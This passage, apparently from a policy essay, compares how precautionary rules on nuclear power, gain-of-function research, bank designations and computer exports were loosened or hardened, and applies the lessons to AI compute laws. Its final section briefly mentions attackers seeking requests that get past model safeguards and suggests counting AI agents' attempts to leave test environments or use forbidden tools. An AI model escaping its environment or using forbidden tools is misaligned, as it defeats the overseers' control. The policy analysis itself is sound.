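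GE Capital's departure from the list is the best model for a rebuttable presumption. The company knew why the council considered it dangerous, changed those features and asked the council to reconsider. The last two departures followed a change of government, and critics suspected political motives, but the council published its reasons, so outsiders could at least debate them. Mehta notes that in 2023 the council tightened its procedure for adding companies to the list, and that in 2026 it proposed undoing part of that change.

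### Nuclear power

In Germany, a temporary restriction on nuclear power became permanent even though the technical review was fairly reassuring. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months and shut the oldest reactors while experts reviewed all 17.

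The Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though their protection against some other hazards, such as the crash of a large aircraft, was weaker. An ethics commission, also appointed by the government, recommended abandoning nuclear power within a decade. At the end of June the Bundestag voted by a large majority to do so. Eight reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023.

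Engineers had determined whether German reactors shared Fukushima's faults, but parliament was deciding whether Germans should accept any risk of that kind, which no inspection could settle. The case is also a less clear precedent for an indefinite AI pause than people who fear one tend to suggest. An earlier government had already legislated for a nuclear exit in 2002, so the moratorium ended a brief departure from a policy that many voters had supported for years.

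The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor added requirements through the 1970s, and more followed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Although nobody announced a ban, the NRC authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, when it approved four. Two of them, at Vogtle in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The companies building the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017.

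How much of this the regulator caused is disputed. Reactor orders had collapsed before the accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020, *Joule*) found that indirect expenses such as supervising labour accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings.

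The NRC treated existing reactors quite differently. It originally licensed them to run for 40 years, began extending licences to 60 years in 2000, and has since extended some to 80. Those plants had decades of operating records that engineers could inspect, whereas a new design had no record and little chance of acquiring one because hardly anyone was building reactors.

It is also hard to show that a low dose of radiation is harmless, because any effect is too small for studies to separate from ordinary cancer rates. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and is zero only when the dose is zero. Companies must therefore keep exposure as low as is reasonably achievable, and this standard can become stricter as technology improves.

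Politicians have recently tried to reverse the tightening of US nuclear rules. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to work more efficiently and cut fees for some applicants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its assumption about low doses of radiation, and rewrite its rules. His order cited the electricity needs of industries such as AI. The pressure to loosen the rules came mainly from demand for electricity, after decades in which the reactors' safety record had not been enough to get them loosened.

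### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them without ending the whole restriction.

During the pause, the government commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages from the company Gryphon Scientific, and an advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing such projects individually before funding them.

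This looks like the sequence that defenders of compute rules promise, in which a broad restriction is studied and then narrowed. But the assessment could not measure the main danger, a pandemic that began in a laboratory, because there was little data on human error and such an event would be very rare. The disagreement therefore continued, and the COVID-19 pandemic made it far more bitter. The evidence had been good enough to narrow the restriction, but it did not keep it narrow after the public mood changed, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

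### What separates the cases

| Case | Could officials measure the danger? | Safe experience | Who could loosen the rule | Users who wanted it looser | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Partly, by experiment | Grew quickly | NIH's director | Biologists, then biotechnology firms | Loosened on evidence |
| Twin-engine airliners | Yes | Millions of flying hours | The FAA | Airlines and aircraft makers | Loosened on evidence |
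| Fast computers | No | Hard to observe | The executive branch, after reporting to Congress | Computer makers | Loosened through obsolescence |
| Bank-size line | Partly | A few calm years | Congress | Regional banks | Loosened under pressure |
| German reactors | Disputed | Decades | Parliament | Power companies, facing a hostile public | Hardened |
| New US reactors | By calculation | Little for new designs | The NRC | Few until recently | Hardened, now loosening |
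| Gain-of-function research | Hardly | Disputed | The White House and health department | A small group of virologists | Loosened, then paused again |

Users pressed for looser rules in every case where a rule was loosened, including the two where evidence justified the change. Lobbying therefore seems to help loosen rules whether or not the evidence supports it. In the two cases where it did, the danger could also be tested or counted, experience accumulated quickly, and an agency could act without a vote in the legislature.

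These seven cases can't show how often precautionary rules are loosened on evidence, even though two of them were, because each case is famous as an example of its outcome. Rules that expired quietly are harder to find, as are minor ones that have survived unnoticed for decades. To estimate how often precautionary rules are loosened, a researcher would have to list every such rule that some group of agencies adopted in a given period and track what happened to each. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features, particularly when the features tend to occur together.

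### How AI compares

AI differs most from aviation in measurement, because someone planning an attack will search for the request that gets past a model's safeguards, while engine failures are rarely deliberate. A low failure rate among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker. The comparison works better for accidents. Regulators could count attempts by AI agents to leave their test environments or use forbidden tools, much as the FAA counts engine shutdowns, without waiting for a disaster. The incident reports that the EU and California require could become the start of such a count if companies define incidents in the same way and also report how much their agents were used.

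Experience with an AI model accumulates very fast. If a million people each use a model for 15 minutes a day, they produce 250,000 hours of use in one day, which matches the number of engine-hours the FAA wanted from a fleet. But the next model may behave differently. An airline flies the same type of engine for decades, whereas AI companies, unlike reactor owners, replace their best models within months. Older models therefore have a record, as America's existing reactors do, but each new frontier model has to build its own, like a new reactor design. The current compute laws still let companies release new models and build up that record, which a moratorium would prevent.

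Who can loosen the rules varies by jurisdiction. Like NIH and the FAA, the European Commission can loosen its rule without new legislation, in its case by raising the threshold or exempting a model. In California, New York and Illinois, the legislature has to act. American presidents raised the computer limit five times between 1999 and 2002 because they didn't need Congress to vote for each increase. If they had, the limit might well have remained far below the speed of an office computer. The state thresholds could become outdated in the same way.

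AI companies are a stronger lobby than virologists or even computer makers, but they may not use that strength to loosen rules based on training compute. The export limit on computers blocked sales, and the industry fought it for years even though the stakes were modest. China bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3 per cent of US exports of such goods. California's law blocks no sales, so companies have less reason to fight it than the EU's costlier duties or any future rule that makes them wait for permission to release a model.
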